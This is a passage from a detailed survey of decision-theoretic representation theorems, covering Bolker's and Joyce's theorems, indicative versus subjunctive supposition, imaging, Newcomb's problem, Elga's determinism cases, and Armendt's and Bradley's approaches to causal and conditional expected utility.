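If we read the ranking as a ranking of choices, averaging becomes doubtful. Suppose a predictor that is right 90% of the time has put $100 behind whichever of two doors it expects you to choose, and you think you are equally likely to choose either. CDT holds the probability that the money is behind the left door fixed at 1/2, so each door has a causal expected value of $50. But you expect to get $90, because you will probably pick the door with the money. Lewis's formula gives $90 for "left or right" but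 $50 for each door alone. A causal decision theorist can reasonably reply that "left or right" isn't an option and so has no place in a ranking of choices. But then the ranking does not cover the whole algebra, and Bolker's theorem does not apply to it.

Broome accepts the causal objection to Jeffrey's theory as a theory of decision, at least for the sake of argument. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, you and a twin who thinks like you each choose to be nice or nasty. You each get 5 if you are both nice and 1 if you are both nasty. If only one of you is nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets nothing. If your twin has a 90% chance of doing whatever you do, being nice has a desirability of 4.5 and being nasty 1.6. Yet you do better by being nasty whatever she does. Broome thinks such cases are common. People deciding whether to join a trade union are often similar enough for their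 choices to be correlated, and a government considering whether to expand the money supply faces a public that has probably predicted its decision.

Broome argues that Jeffrey's theory is unharmed as a theory of valuation. You ought to be nasty, but in a natural sense it would be better for you if you were nice, and CDT cannot express this. He concedes that valuation must ultimately be connected with decision, though perhaps indirectly. For example, a government may need to work out how good various outcomes would be for people before it decides anything, and the relevant sense of "good" need not be the one that guides those people's own choices. This defence keeps the theorem but gives up much of what Jeffrey wanted from it, since the first edition of *The Logic of Decision* told agents to choose the act with the greatest desirability.

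Joyce similarly calls Bolker's theorem the "gold standard" among representation theorems but rejects Jeffrey's rule for choosing acts. In his view, Jeffrey found the correct theory of "pure" rationality, the theory of which beliefs and desires a person can rationally have together. He treats the theory of what to do given those beliefs and desires as separate. He thinks CDT also needs Jeffrey's theory, applied to what the agent believes and wants on the supposition that they perform an act.

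### A framework and its decision rules

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post by Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025), starts from the distinction between a framework, which represents beliefs and desires, and a decision rule, which determines which act to choose. On their account, Jeffrey–Bolker is a framework in which both EDT and CDT can be stated, and the two rules differ in how supposing an act changes the probabilities.

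Herrmann and colleagues favour Jeffrey's framework because they think of an agent as part of the physical world and want a theory to describe the world as that agent sees it. They therefore require "richness", which means that the theory includes every proposition the agent can consider, including propositions about what the agent will do. They also require "austerity", which means that the theory includes nothing the agent considers impossible. Savage's framework fails the richness requirement because it gives acts no probabilities. It fails the austerity requirement because it requires preferences about acts such as one that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. In Jeffrey's framework, "I will take one box" is a proposition like any other, and we can leave out whatever the agent considers impossible.

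One reader objected in the comments that Savage's framework can be made rich by broadening what counts as a state, an act or an outcome. It can, but states that include the agent's own choice bring back the problem with Savage's complete histories of the universe, so the framework would become richer but less austere.

Bolker's theorem is needed to show that certain patterns of preference are enough to guarantee that probabilities and desirabilities fitting Jeffrey's formula exist. A second reader asked why we couldn't simply adopt that formula and the probability axioms as axioms instead. That seems to be enough for someone who only wants to calculate desirabilities.

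A third objection concerned a seven-day experiment. Each day you choose between two envelopes, one of which contains $100, and then forget your choice. The money is placed at random on the first day, and after that it goes into the envelope you didn't pick the day before. You cannot randomize. The reader argued that no probability for "the money is in envelope 1 today" leads to sensible behaviour, so richness is too strong a condition. The reply was that richness only covers propositions the agent has opinions about, and that "today" needs a precise meaning.

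We can also answer more directly if we are willing to treat "today" as equally likely to be any of the seven days. Someone who makes the same choice every day can win only on the first day, so the probability that the envelope they pick contains the money is 1/2 × 1/7 = 1/14, whichever envelope they pick. If they think they are equally likely to pick either, the unconditional probability that the money is in envelope 1 is still 1/2. The reader's puzzle comes from using 1/2 to evaluate a choice that is correlated with where the money is. Jeffrey's formula uses 1/14 instead.

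Austerity may not be neutral between decision rules. Another reader wondered how it fits with counterfactuals, since CDT depends on what would happen if the agent did something they may be sure they won't do. One author replied that much apparently counterfactual talk is really about the future. For example, saying "I should have entered the other room" can be a way of learning which room to enter next time. But the author conceded that some versions of CDT would violate a strong form of austerity, even if they required less of the agent than Savage does.

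Probabilities are not unique in this framework, which is a further obstacle to neutrality. In the example of the bet on heads, suppose that betting doesn't affect the coin. A follower of CDT then uses the unconditional probability of heads. With the original numbers this is 1/2, and betting has a causal expected utility of 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−1) = 0, the same as not betting. With the transformed numbers the probability of heads is 5/8, and betting has a causal expected utility of 5/8 × 2/3 + 3/8 × (−2) = −1/3, while not betting still has 0. Both representations give the same ranking of news, and a follower of EDT is indifferent on both, but a follower of CDT is indifferent on the first and rejects the bet on the second.

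Mongin and Baccelli raise the same kind of problem for Bradley, who tries to recover Savage's formula inside Jeffrey's theory. A follower of EDT can work out which option to choose from any ranking of theirs that satisfies Bolker's axioms. A follower of CDT also has to know which of the many probability functions that fit the ranking is theirs, and this requires something like Joyce's confidence ranking.

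## Joyce's theorem for belief and preference under a supposition

EDT had Bolker's theorem, and Joyce thought that CDT had nothing as good. Gibbard's result relies on Savage's constant acts, and Armendt's requires acts that could offset any good or bad fortune, even the end of life on Earth. In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce builds on Bolker's theorem to prove one result that can serve both theories. He starts from the fact that both evaluate an act by supposing that the agent performs it, though they differ in how they suppose it.

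### Two ways to suppose the same thing

*Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions* (Elstein and Williams 2014) illustrates the difference with an example about President Nixon, alone in his office in the 1970s. If we suppose that he had pressed the nuclear button, we conclude that the Russians would have retaliated and there would have been a devastating war. If we suppose instead that he did in fact press it, we conclude that something must have stopped the launch, because we know there was no nuclear war.

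We can suppose subjunctively that Nixon had pressed the button, or indicatively that he did press it. According to Joyce (1999), in *A General Theory of Conditional Beliefs*, people never have to revise anything they are certain of when they suppose something indicatively. So if we suppose that Nixon did press the button, we stay certain that there was no war. We can give up that certainty under the subjunctive supposition, because pressing the button might have started a war.

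Subjunctive supposition is also useful outside decision theory. Elstein and Williams imagine investigators who have just seen an explosion and want to know which chemical was present. If they suppose indicatively that it was chemical X, they remain certain that there was an explosion, so they learn nothing about X. They have to ask instead whether there would have been an explosion if X had been present.

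For indicative supposition we can use ordinary conditional probability. For subjunctive supposition Joyce uses imaging, a method that David Lewis introduced in 1976. Take Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, and an agent who thinks they are equally likely to take one box or both. The box is then full with probability 1/2. Supposing that they take one box has these effects:

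| Possibility | Before supposing | Indicative supposition | Subjunctive supposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, and full | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| One box, and empty | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Both boxes, and full | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, and empty | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning removes the last two rows and doubles the other two, so the total is 1 again. Imaging moves the probability in each of the last two rows to the row that would have held if the agent had taken one box. The agent's choice doesn't affect the contents, so the 0.05 goes to "one box, and full" and the 0.45 to "one box, and empty".

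If the agent supposes taking both boxes, the probability of "full" is 0.1 under indicative supposition and again 0.5 under subjunctive supposition. Indicative supposition therefore gives EDT's figures of $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both, while subjunctive supposition gives CDT's figures of $500,000 and $501,000.

Imaging can change the probabilities of the states. Blackwell (2023), in *Representing Suppositional Decision Theories with Sets of Desirable Gambles*, quotes an example of Joyce's in which a man in a seedy neighbourhood offers to "protect" your car for $10. Drivers who refuse always find their windshields smashed, which costs them $400, and drivers who pay find their cars intact. To image on refusing, we move the probability of "pay, and intact" to "refuse, and smashed", because refusing causes the windshield to be smashed. Refusing then costs $400 and paying costs $10,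 the same as when we use conditional probabilities.

If I turn down a bet on a coin and there is no fact about whether I would have won, a more general form of imaging splits the probability, sending half of it to winning and half to losing. *Decision and foreknowledge* describes an imaging function as one that takes a possible world and returns a probability distribution, which measures the act's tendency in that world to bring about each possible result. Lewis's dependency hypotheses also give a form of imaging. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, writes it as

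P(X supposing A) = Σ P(K) · P(X | A & K)

where the sum is over dependency hypotheses K. This is the rule behind Skyrms's K-expectation.

### What counts as a supposition

Write P(X ‖ C) for the probability of X on the supposition that C. Joyce calls P(· ‖ ·) a supposition function if it meets three conditions for every C that the agent may suppose:

- **Coherence.** P(· ‖ C) is a probability function.
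- **Certainty.** P(C ‖ C) = 1.
- **Regularity.** P(X ‖ C) ≥ P(X & C).

Regularity means that possibilities in which C is true cannot lose probability when we suppose C. Conditioning scales up their probabilities by the same factor. Imaging keeps the original probability of each and adds any probability moved from possibilities in which C is false.

These conditions are weak. In Newcomb's problem, regularity requires P(full ‖ one box) to be at least 0.45 and P(empty ‖ one box) to be at least 0.05, so P(full ‖ one box) can lie anywhere from 0.45 to 0.95. P(full ‖ both boxes) can lie anywhere from 0.05 to 0.55. Someone could use 0.7 and 0.3, halfway between the values EDT and CDT use, which would make one-boxing worth $700,000 and two-boxing worth $301,000. Their supposition function would meet all three conditions even though they were following neither theory.

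What distinguishes conditioning from the alternatives is Bayes's Rule. In Joyce's formulation it requires that

P(X ‖ C) · P(Y & C) = P(Y ‖ C) · P(X & C)

This means that supposing C leaves the relative probabilities of the possibilities within C unchanged. Let C be "one box", X "full" and Y "empty". With the indicative figures, both sides are 0.045. With the subjunctive figures, the left side is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 and the right side is 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225.

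### One formula for both theories

Given a supposition function and a utility u(w) for each fully specified possibility w, Joyce defines the desirability of X on the supposition that C as

V(X ‖ C) = Σ [P(w & X ‖ C) / P(X ‖ C)] · u(w)

This is Jeffrey's formula with P(· ‖ C) in place of the agent's actual probabilities. The decision rule is to choose the act A with the highest V(A ‖ A), its desirability on the supposition that the agent performs it. If supposing is conditioning, V(A ‖ A) equals Jeffrey's V(A), and the rule is EDT. If supposing is imaging, it equals causal expected utility, and the rule is CDT.

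The causal version is partition invariant for the same reason that Jeffrey's theory is. The right/wrong table for Newcomb's problem, which caused trouble for two-boxers in Savage's framework, is an example. On the subjunctive supposition that the agent takes one box, "right" and "wrong" each have probability 0.5, and the agent gets $1,000,000 under "right" and nothing under "wrong". On the supposition that they take both, the probabilities are the same, but the payoffs are $1,000 and $1,001,000. The expected payoffs are $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both, as on the full/empty table. A causal decision theorist therefore no longer has to find the correct set of states before calculating, although they do need the correct way of supposing.

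Joyce's approach also helps with the predictor's two doors, which CDT values at $50 each although you expect $90 overall. In Joyce's theory, the $50 for each door comes from supposing that you choose that door, and the $90 comes from supposing nothing in particular. These figures do not conflict with Bolker's averaging axiom, which applies only to propositions compared under the same supposition.

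### The two rankings and the seven axioms

So far we have assumed the supposition function and the utilities. The theorem derives both from two rankings. The conditional likelihood ranking compares how likely X is on the supposition that C with how likely Y is on the supposition that D, where C and D come from a set of conditions that includes all the available acts. For example, an agent facing Newcomb's problem might consider "full" more likely on the supposition that they take one box than on the supposition that they take both. The conditional preference ranking compares desirability in the same way.

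The axioms are, in outline:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1 | Supposing something you are already certain of changes neither ranking. |
| 2 | On the supposition that C, you are certain of C. |
| 3 | Under any one supposition, your beliefs obey the laws of comparative probability, your preferences obey Bolker's axioms, and the two fit together. |
| 4 | Likelihood comparisons between suppositions are complete, transitive and additive, and they respect regularity. |
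| 5 | Preference comparisons between suppositions are complete and transitive, and supposing something does not change how much you want a fully specified possibility. |
| 6 | Overlapping desirabilities connect any two suppositions, either directly or through a chain of others. |
| 7 | Preferences and likelihood comparisons between suppositions fit together. |

Joyce presents axioms 1 to 3 as the fundamental laws for belief and desire under a single supposition. Axiom 3 follows from a principle he thinks most decision theorists would accept, that the same laws of rationality bind people whether or not they are supposing anything. The principle leaves open what those laws are, so he adds his own view that they are Bolker's axioms together with the laws of comparative probability. Transitivity, additivity, regularity, axiom 7 and the part of axiom 5 about fully specified possibilities are also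 requirements of rationality. Joyce thinks supposition affects belief directly and desire only through belief.

Other parts of the axioms are structural, meaning they make the proof work but a rational person could violate them. One is completeness, which requires, for example, an opinion on whether snow next March, supposing I take one box, is more likely than a rise in the price of gold, supposing I take both. Another is atomlessness, which Joyce takes from Bolker in axiom 3. Joyce finds both acceptable if we read them as conditions on how a person's opinions could be extended. I don't need an opinion about snow and gold, but it must be possible to add one without violating the other axioms.

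Axioms 4 and 5 also contain technical conditions to ensure that real numbers can represent the rankings. For example, if X given C is more likely than Y given D, there must be a more specific version of X that is exactly as likely given C as Y is given D. This rules out infinitesimal probabilities. Axiom 6 is also structural. Joyce admits that a representation could exist without it, but says any such representation would be very odd and rules these cases out "by fiat".

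### Putting every supposition on one scale

The proof first treats each supposition separately, considering only comparisons made under the supposition that a given condition C holds. By axiom 3, an extended version of Bolker's theorem applies to these comparisons and yields a probability function P(· ‖ C) and a desirability function V(· ‖ C). The probability function is unique because the agent's likelihood comparisons rule out the alternatives that preferences alone would allow. The desirability function is unique apart from its unit and zero point.

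Axiom 4 lets us compare probabilities across suppositions. If we divide the possibilities under C into n equally likely cells, and do the same under D, a cell under C must be as likely as a cell under D. If it were more likely, additivity would make the n cells under C more likely in total than the n cells under D, but both totals are certainties. We can then measure the probability of any proposition under either supposition by counting cells, much as in Savage's proof.

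The desirabilities are harder to compare, because at this stage each supposition has its own scale. Someone with a Celsius thermometer and a Fahrenheit one could work out the conversion by measuring two temperatures on both. Joyce's "test configurations" similarly provide two points of comparison between the desirability scales. Each consists of two incompatible propositions X₁ and X₂ under C, and two incompatible propositions Y₁ and Y₂ under D. The agent prefers X₁ to X₂, but is indifferent between X₁ given C and Y₁ given D, and between X₂ given C and Y₂ given D.

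In Newcomb's problem, suppose that the scale for one-boxing gives "empty" 0 and "full" 100, and that the scale for two-boxing gives "empty" 0 and "full" 1. Let X₁ and X₂ be two possible reports about the opaque box, worth 80 and 20 on the scale for one-boxing. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be two reports worth 0.799 and 0.199 on the scale for two-boxing, and suppose the agent finds them exactly as good as X₁ and X₂ respectively. To convert the two-boxing scale to the one-boxing scale, we multiply by

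(80 − 20) / (0.799 − 0.199) = 100

and add 80 − 100 × 0.799 = 0.1. On the common scale, taking both boxes is worth 0.1 if the opaque box is empty and 100.1 if it is full. One unit is therefore worth $10,000, and the extra 0.1 is the $1,000 in the clear box. We can now compare the two acts:

- Subjunctive: 50 for one box and 0.5 × 100 + 0.1 = 50.1 for both
- Indicative: 90 for one box and 0.1 × 100 + 0.1 = 10.1 for both

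This conversion is correct by construction for the two pairs of reports, but it must also be correct for other propositions. The agent can, for example, compare the disjunction "X₁ or X₂" given C with "Y₁ or Y₂" given D. Since the better reports, X₁ and Y₁, are equally good, and so are the worse ones, X₂ and Y₂, the first disjunction should be preferable only if X₁ makes up a larger share of its probability than Y₁ does of the second's. Axiom 7 requires the agent's likelihood comparisons to agree with this. If X₂ given C is as likely as Y₂ given D, for instance, the agent must prefer the first disjunction exactly when X₁ given C is more likely than Y₁ given D. Joyce shows that the conversion then works for all propositions to which the agent gives positive probability under the two suppositions, and that no other conversion does.

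Two suppositions share a test configuration only if their ranges of desirability overlap. If everything that could happen under one is better than everything that could happen under the other, we can't tell from the agent's preferences between them how much better it is. Axiom 6 supplies a chain of other suppositions linking the two, each with a range that overlaps the next, and we convert from one scale to the next along the chain. Choosing a unit and a zero for one supposition therefore fixes the scale for all the others.

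By Joyce's Theorem 7.4, if the two rankings obey axioms 1 to 7, there is a supposition function that represents the likelihood ranking, and a desirability function that satisfies the formula for V(X ‖ C) and represents the preference ranking. The supposition function is unique, and V and u are unique up to a choice of unit and zero.

Uniqueness matters particularly to causal decision theorists because, under Bolker's theorem, two representations of the same preferences can lead to different causal verdicts, as happened with the bet on heads. Joyce's theorem allows only one supposition function, so there is only one causal verdict. The axioms don't require acts to be independent of states, so the theorem also applies when the two are correlated.

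### What makes the theory causal or evidential

The seven axioms are neutral between EDT and CDT. To obtain either theory, we have to add a constraint on the likelihood ranking. An evidential decision theorist adds a comparative version of the laws of conditional probability. A causal decision theorist adds whatever they think is needed to represent causal beliefs. If there is always a fact about how things would have turned out, a natural constraint is that

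X given C is at least as likely as Y given D if and only if C □→ X is at least as likely as D □→ Y

If there isn't always such a fact, the probabilities of the conditionals only set limits on P(X ‖ C). It must be at least the probability of "if C were true, X would be true" and at most one minus the probability of "if C were true, X would be false". For the coin bet I turned down, these limits could be 0 and 1, which allows the obvious answer of 1/2.

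The theorem does not justify either constraint, and Joyce doesn't suggest that it does. In his 2000 article, he states "without argument" his view that a decision rule must take account of what the agent thinks their acts will cause, and that these beliefs do not reduce to conditional probabilities of propositions with no causal content. He claims that the theorem removes an apparent advantage of EDT, and it does. But a one-boxer and a two-boxer can both obey all seven axioms, so the theorem gives neither a reason to change their mind.

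EDT gains less from the theorem. If supposition is conditioning, the desirability of X given C is just the desirability of "X and C", which Jeffrey's theory already provides. Joyce concedes that the theorem adds nothing new to the standard form of EDT. The benefit comes from a more general kind of conditional probability, which lets people compare acts they are certain they won't perform.

### A difference of standpoint

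Joyce uses the theorem to support his view that EDT and CDT disagree about which epistemic perspective an agent should take when evaluating acts. He holds that the two theories do not disagree about value, because "all value is news value" from some such perspective.

This is right about the utilities of fully specified possibilities. A one-boxer and a two-boxer can agree about how good it would be to have the million, the thousand, both or neither. It is less clear that the theorem establishes anything more about value. Lewis described the same disagreement differently. According to Williams's *Counterfactual desire as belief* (2010), he took EDT to be a theory of how desirable a prospect is, and CDT to be a theory of how choiceworthy it is. If you woke up the next day with no memory of your choice and cared only about money, you would probably hope that you had taken one box, even if you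 thought taking both was rational. Lewis would say that what you desire differs from what you should choose. Joyce would say that you are now evaluating the same acts from an indicative standpoint. The formula for V(X ‖ C) fits either description, so any reason to prefer Joyce's must come from elsewhere.

"News value" is also a slightly strange name for V(A ‖ A), the number that determines which act to choose. On the supposition that you do A, you are already certain that you do, so learning it would tell you nothing. V(A ‖ A) is how good your overall situation is on that supposition. Joyce seems to accept this, since he says the goal of action is to produce the best state of affairs after the act.

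In Richard Bradley's theory of conditional desire, by contrast, we should neither desire an event nor be averse to it on the supposition that it will occur. Applied to acts, this means that every act has a desirability of zero on its own supposition, so Joyce's decision rule gives no basis for comparing them. In effect, Bradley sets the zero point for each supposition at the agent's overall situation under that supposition, which discards the comparisons that test configurations recover. Joyce replies that it is more plausible, and more useful in theory, to let people care about things they know or assume will happen. *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions* (Bradley 2022) discusses this and other challenges to Bradley's views. Joyce's position seems stronger for choosing between acts, because an agent has to be able to judge that things would be better if they did one thing rather than another.

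### Belief as a starting point, and opinions the agent lacks

Joyce takes the likelihood ranking as one of his two starting points, so his theorem doesn't derive expected utility from preference alone. Mongin and Baccelli's objection to his confidence ranking therefore applies here too. A causal decision theorist has to assume even more, because the likelihood comparisons must already reflect the agent's opinions about what would happen if they acted in various ways.

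Joyce thinks this is how it should be. He traces the idea that preferences determine beliefs to behaviourism, and in particular to three assumptions he rejects: that psychology should study only what we can observe, that preferences reduce to behaviour, and that the rationality of a belief depends only on its role in producing action. He also says that theories which derive unique probabilities from preference do so mostly by "smoke and mirrors". These theories require that for any two events X and Y, there are prospects A and B such that A's outcome if X happens is exactly as desirable as B's outcome if Y happens. If X is wonderful and Y is terrible, there may be no plausible prospects like this.

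Completeness bothers Joyce more. He assumes it to simplify the proof, but says it "should ultimately be dispensed with". Blackwell works on a related problem by letting a set of probability functions represent an agent's beliefs. Such an agent prefers A to B if every function in the set gives A a higher expected utility on the appropriate supposition. Agents who are unsure what to believe may then have no preference between two acts.

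In Newcomb's problem, this can affect evidential and causal decision theorists differently. Suppose an agent believes only that the predictor is right between 50% and 90% of the time. A follower of EDT has no preference between the options, because one-boxing scores higher only if the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, and the range includes accuracies above and below that. A follower of CDT prefers two-boxing by $1,000 on every function in the set, however vague their beliefs about what is in the box.

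Blackwell shows that we can represent any suppositional theory of this kind with a set of gambles that the agent finds desirable. For theories based on general imaging, which include the main versions of CDT, we can keep the set that represents the agent's current beliefs and change only the gamble that stands for each act. This does not work in general for EDT, which needs a different set. The result helps with incomplete beliefs, but it assumes a finite number of possibilities and a known utility function. It therefore doesn't replace Joyce's theorem, which derives the utilities.

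### Counterfactuals or chances

A 2001 review in the *Philosophical Review* praised Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* for clarifying the foundations of decision theory in general and causal decision theory in particular. Later critics have focused on the notion of subjunctive supposition.

Joyce thought the various formulations of CDT differed little. Williams disagrees, and argues that using imaging can lead to terrible choices. In his "devil's game", you flip a coin a large number of times. If every flip lands heads, you go to hell, and otherwise you get two sweets. If you don't play, you get one sweet. On some theories of counterfactuals, including Lewis's and one that Williams has defended, "if you flipped the coin a billion times, it wouldn't land heads every time" is simply true when nobody flips it. Imaging then gives no weight to hell, so playing has the higher expected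 utility.

The chance of hell is tiny, but hell can be bad enough to outweigh this. With n flips, the chance of all heads is 1/2ⁿ. If hell is as bad as losing 4 × 2ⁿ sweets, the expected value of playing is about 2 − 4 = −2, compared with 1 for not playing. Williams concludes that we should formulate CDT with chances or a K-partition instead. By contrast, *The Faulty Signal Problem* argues that Lewis's version, which conditions on the act within each dependency hypothesis, still treats the agent as a producer of evidence, and that imaging better respects the agent's causal views.

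Joyce's theorem leaves open how to suppose subjunctively, so the devil's game counts against one way of doing so rather than against the theorem. Elstein and Williams keep Joyce's formulation of CDT as their basic one, but argue that subjunctive supposition should follow conditional chance. If you are sure that the chance of B given A is 0.8, B should have probability 0.8 on the supposition that A. If you are unsure of the chance, you should use its expected value. On this view, you should refuse to play the devil's game.

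But chances do not always meet Joyce's conditions. Elstein and Williams mention someone who has learned from a reliable oracle that a fair coin now in the air will land heads. Say this person is 99% sure of heads and, independently, 80% sure that they will bet on it. The probability that they bet and the coin lands heads is about 0.79. The chance of heads if they bet is only 0.5, so supposing in line with the chances violates regularity. Elstein and Williams are reluctant to make an exception for oracles, and leave open what such a person should do. So if supposition follows chance without exception, Joyce's theorem applies to most ordinary decisions but not to this one.

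### Two verdicts that no supposition function can give

Joyce thought that any reasonable decision theory should be expressible in his form. Elga shows that this requirement creates a problem for causal decision theorists. He describes two decisions in which you can raise your hand or keep it down. Let D be the proposition that a particular set of deterministic laws of nature is true, and suppose you think D is more likely than not. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that you raise your hand now. You are certain that your choice doesn't influence D or H.

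In "Betting on the laws", your only aim is to endorse D if it is true and deny it if it is false, and raising your hand counts as endorsing D. Since D is probably true, it seems obvious that you should raise your hand. In "Newcomb on the past", you get a large prize M if H is true, whatever you do, and a small prize T for keeping your hand down. This has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, so the reasoning that supports taking both boxes also supports keeping your hand down.

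If D and H are both true, you raise your hand. If D is true and H is false, you don't. A supposition function must therefore assign probabilities of this form:

| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise your hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Keep it down | 0 | d | e | f |

In "Betting on the laws", you are right with probability a if you raise your hand and d + f if you keep it down, so the first verdict requires a to be greater than d + f. In "Newcomb on the past", raising your hand has value M(a + b) and keeping it down has value Md + T. For keeping it down to be better however large M is compared with T, a + b must be no greater than d. But then a is also no greater than d, so it can't be greater than d + f, and no supposition function gives both verdicts. Elga's definition leaves out regularity, so the result covers every supposition function in Joyce's sense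 and others too.

Evidential decision theorists can reject the second verdict. Some causal decision theorists reject it too, using counterfactuals that hold the laws of nature fixed and let the past vary. Others reject the first verdict, arguing that if determinism is true, we have a kind of influence over which laws hold. Elga reports that Joyce, discussing a very similar case in 2016, denied that it was a genuine Newcomb problem because he found no suitable partition of dependency hypotheses for it.

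Elga gives this reply some support. Suppose the probabilities of both D and H stay the same whichever act you suppose. Then a and e must both equal P(D), and a + b must equal d. Since d, e and f add up to 1, 2a + b + f = 1, so P(D) is at most 1/2. Someone who thinks D is more likely than not therefore cannot hold both probabilities fixed. But as Elga notes, one could equally conclude that the cases are genuine decisions and that the correct theory of choice does not have Joyce's form. Joyce's reply keeps this form for the theory, but then people who think determinism is probably true cannot always follow the usual causal advice to hold fixed their opinions about everything they can't influence.

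## Other theorems for causal expected utility

Joyce's theorem assumes that the agent has a likelihood ranking as well as a preference ranking. Other theorems assume only a preference ranking and differ mainly in what the agent must have preferences about.

### Preferences under a hypothesis

Armendt based his theorem for CDT on Peter Fishburn's 1973 theory of conditional utility, in which an agent ranks propositions, and lotteries over propositions, under various hypotheses. For example, on the hypothesis that I am in hospital with a serious illness, I very much want to have medical insurance. On the hypothesis that I have insurance, I still don't want to be in hospital. So wanting one thing on the hypothesis of another differs from wanting both together. If they were the same, I would want insurance on the first hypothesis exactly as much as I want to be in hospital on the second.

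Write U(A, H) for the utility of A on the hypothesis H. If H₁, H₂ and so on are the different ways H could be true, Fishburn's equation is

U(A, H) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | H) · U(A, Hᵢ)

The weights depend on the hypothesis and not on A. With no hypothesis, the weights are the unconditional probabilities, as in Savage's formula. If the agent evaluates A on the hypothesis that they do A, the weights are probabilities conditional on A, as in Jeffrey's formula.

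Take again the agent who thinks they are equally likely to take one box or both, with a predictor who is right 90% of the time. If they think their choice can't affect the contents, the utilities are:

| | No hypothesis | Hypothesis: I take one box | Hypothesis: I take both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 500,000 | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Take both boxes | 501,000 | 901,000 | 101,000 |

The entry of 901,000 may look odd because it is the utility of taking both boxes on the hypothesis that I take only one. On that hypothesis, the opaque box is probably full, so taking both boxes would be very good. Taking both is $1,000 better in every column. EDT in effect compares 900,000 with 101,000, because it evaluates each act on the hypothesis that I perform it.

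Armendt compares U(A), the utility of an act, with U(A, A), its utility on the supposition that the agent performs it. Armendt treats a difference between the two as a warning sign that Jeffrey's formula may give the wrong answer. My desire to go swimming this afternoon, for example, is normally the same whether or not I suppose that I will go. Jeffrey's formula then gives the right answer, as long as we describe the consequences fully enough. When the two utilities differ, Armendt recommends using a K-partition, a set of possibilities that the agent's choice cannot influence.

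Critics of CDT had complained that finding a K-partition requires a subtler grasp of causal influence than we can expect of people. Armendt's reply is that the agent's preferences already identify suitable partitions. For each act A and each cell K, the agent should be indifferent between

A on the hypothesis K, and A on the hypothesis (A & K)

Joyce calls this condition Value Screening. If I suppose that the opaque box is full, taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 to me, whether or not I also suppose that I take both, so "full" and "empty" satisfy the condition. "Right" and "wrong" violate it because the value of taking both changes when I suppose that I do so. If I suppose only that the predictor is right, the box is equally likely to be full or empty, so taking both is worth $501,000. If I also suppose that I take both, the box must be empty, and taking both is worth $1,000.

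A second condition is that the act, the cell and the consequence together cover everything the agent cares about. When a partition meets both conditions, Armendt proves that U(A) equals Skyrms's K-expectation. The theorem then supports two-boxing for the agent in the table.

### Joyce's two objections

Joyce objects in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* that Value Screening does not refer to causation. He finds it hard to see how a pattern of indifference could reflect causal facts, although he grants that Armendt may have found the role K-partitions play in rational preference.

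Suppose, for example, that someone reads "if I took both boxes" in the backtracking way, so that the predictor would have foreseen a different choice. On the hypothesis that the predictor is right, this person values taking both boxes at $1,000, whatever they are actually about to do. "Right" and "wrong" now pass the test. "Full" fails, because on the hypothesis that the box is full, taking both is worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = $101,000, but it is worth $1,001,000 if we also suppose that they take both. Fishburn's equation still holds for this person, but it gives one-boxing a utility of 900,000 and two-boxing 101,000.

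So Value Screening identifies the possibilities that an agent holds fixed when evaluating acts, whatever the agent's reason for doing so. Armendt comes close to saying this, since he thinks screening often results from beliefs about causal connections but need not.

Joyce's other objection is to Fishburn's axiom that, for any two incompatible hypotheses, there is something the agent would rather have if the first is true than if the second is, and something else for which the reverse holds. Suppose the first hypothesis is that an asteroid destroys all life on Earth in the next five minutes, and the second is that everyone enjoys a thousand years of peace and prosperity. The axiom then requires an act so good in the first case, or so bad in the second, that the agent would rather perform it just before the asteroid hits than in the second case. Joyce calls such an act a "mitigator" and thinks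 there is none in this example.

Like Joyce's test configurations, the axiom is used in the proof to put the utilities under different hypotheses on one scale. If x is better under the first hypothesis than under the second, and y is better under the second than under the first, then some lottery between x and y is equally good under both, which gives the two scales a common point. Fishburn gave examples in which the probabilities and utilities may not be unique without the axiom.

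Armendt concedes that this is a fairly strong condition. He suggests reading such axioms as conditions on a richer set of preferences into which a rational person's actual preferences should fit. Joyce thinks, and I agree, that this defence fails for mitigators, because a reasonable person may regard them as impossible. Joyce's own theorem connects the scales through a chain of overlapping suppositions, so it doesn't require an act that compensates for the end of the world.

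### Preferences over conditional prospects

Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, doubts that the comparisons in theories like Fishburn's and Joyce's are preferences. He compares them to judging the heights of hills. Someone standing in one place can judge how high one hill would look from the church and how high another would look from the bridge. Making one judgement as if at the church and another as if at the bridge, and then comparing the two, is different.

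Bradley's agent therefore judges everything from their present beliefs, but some of the things they judge are conditional, such as the prospect that if it rains, the trip to the seaside will be cancelled. Jeffrey's propositions are the unconditional prospects, and one of Savage's acts is a bundle of conditional ones, for example "if the sixth egg is good, I get a six-egg omelet, and if it is rotten, I get no omelet".

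Bradley's six main axioms include completeness, transitivity and a principle related to Savage's sure-thing principle. Under another, the agent's preference between "if X, then Y" and "if X, then Z" depends on whether the agent prefers X and Y together to X and Z together. The last two extend Bolker's idea of averaging to conditional prospects. He also needs technical conditions. Some of these concern events that the agent considers as likely as not and does not care about, like the coin toss that can be used to measure utility.

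Given all these conditions, there is a unique probability function P and a desirability function V that is unique apart from its scale. For prospects without an "if", V obeys Jeffrey's formula. For a bundle of conditionals whose antecedents X₁, X₂ and so on form a partition,

V(if X₁ then Y₁, if X₂ then Y₂, …) = Σᵢ P(Xᵢ) · V(Xᵢ & Yᵢ)

which has the form of Savage's formula, except that the value of Yᵢ may depend on Xᵢ.

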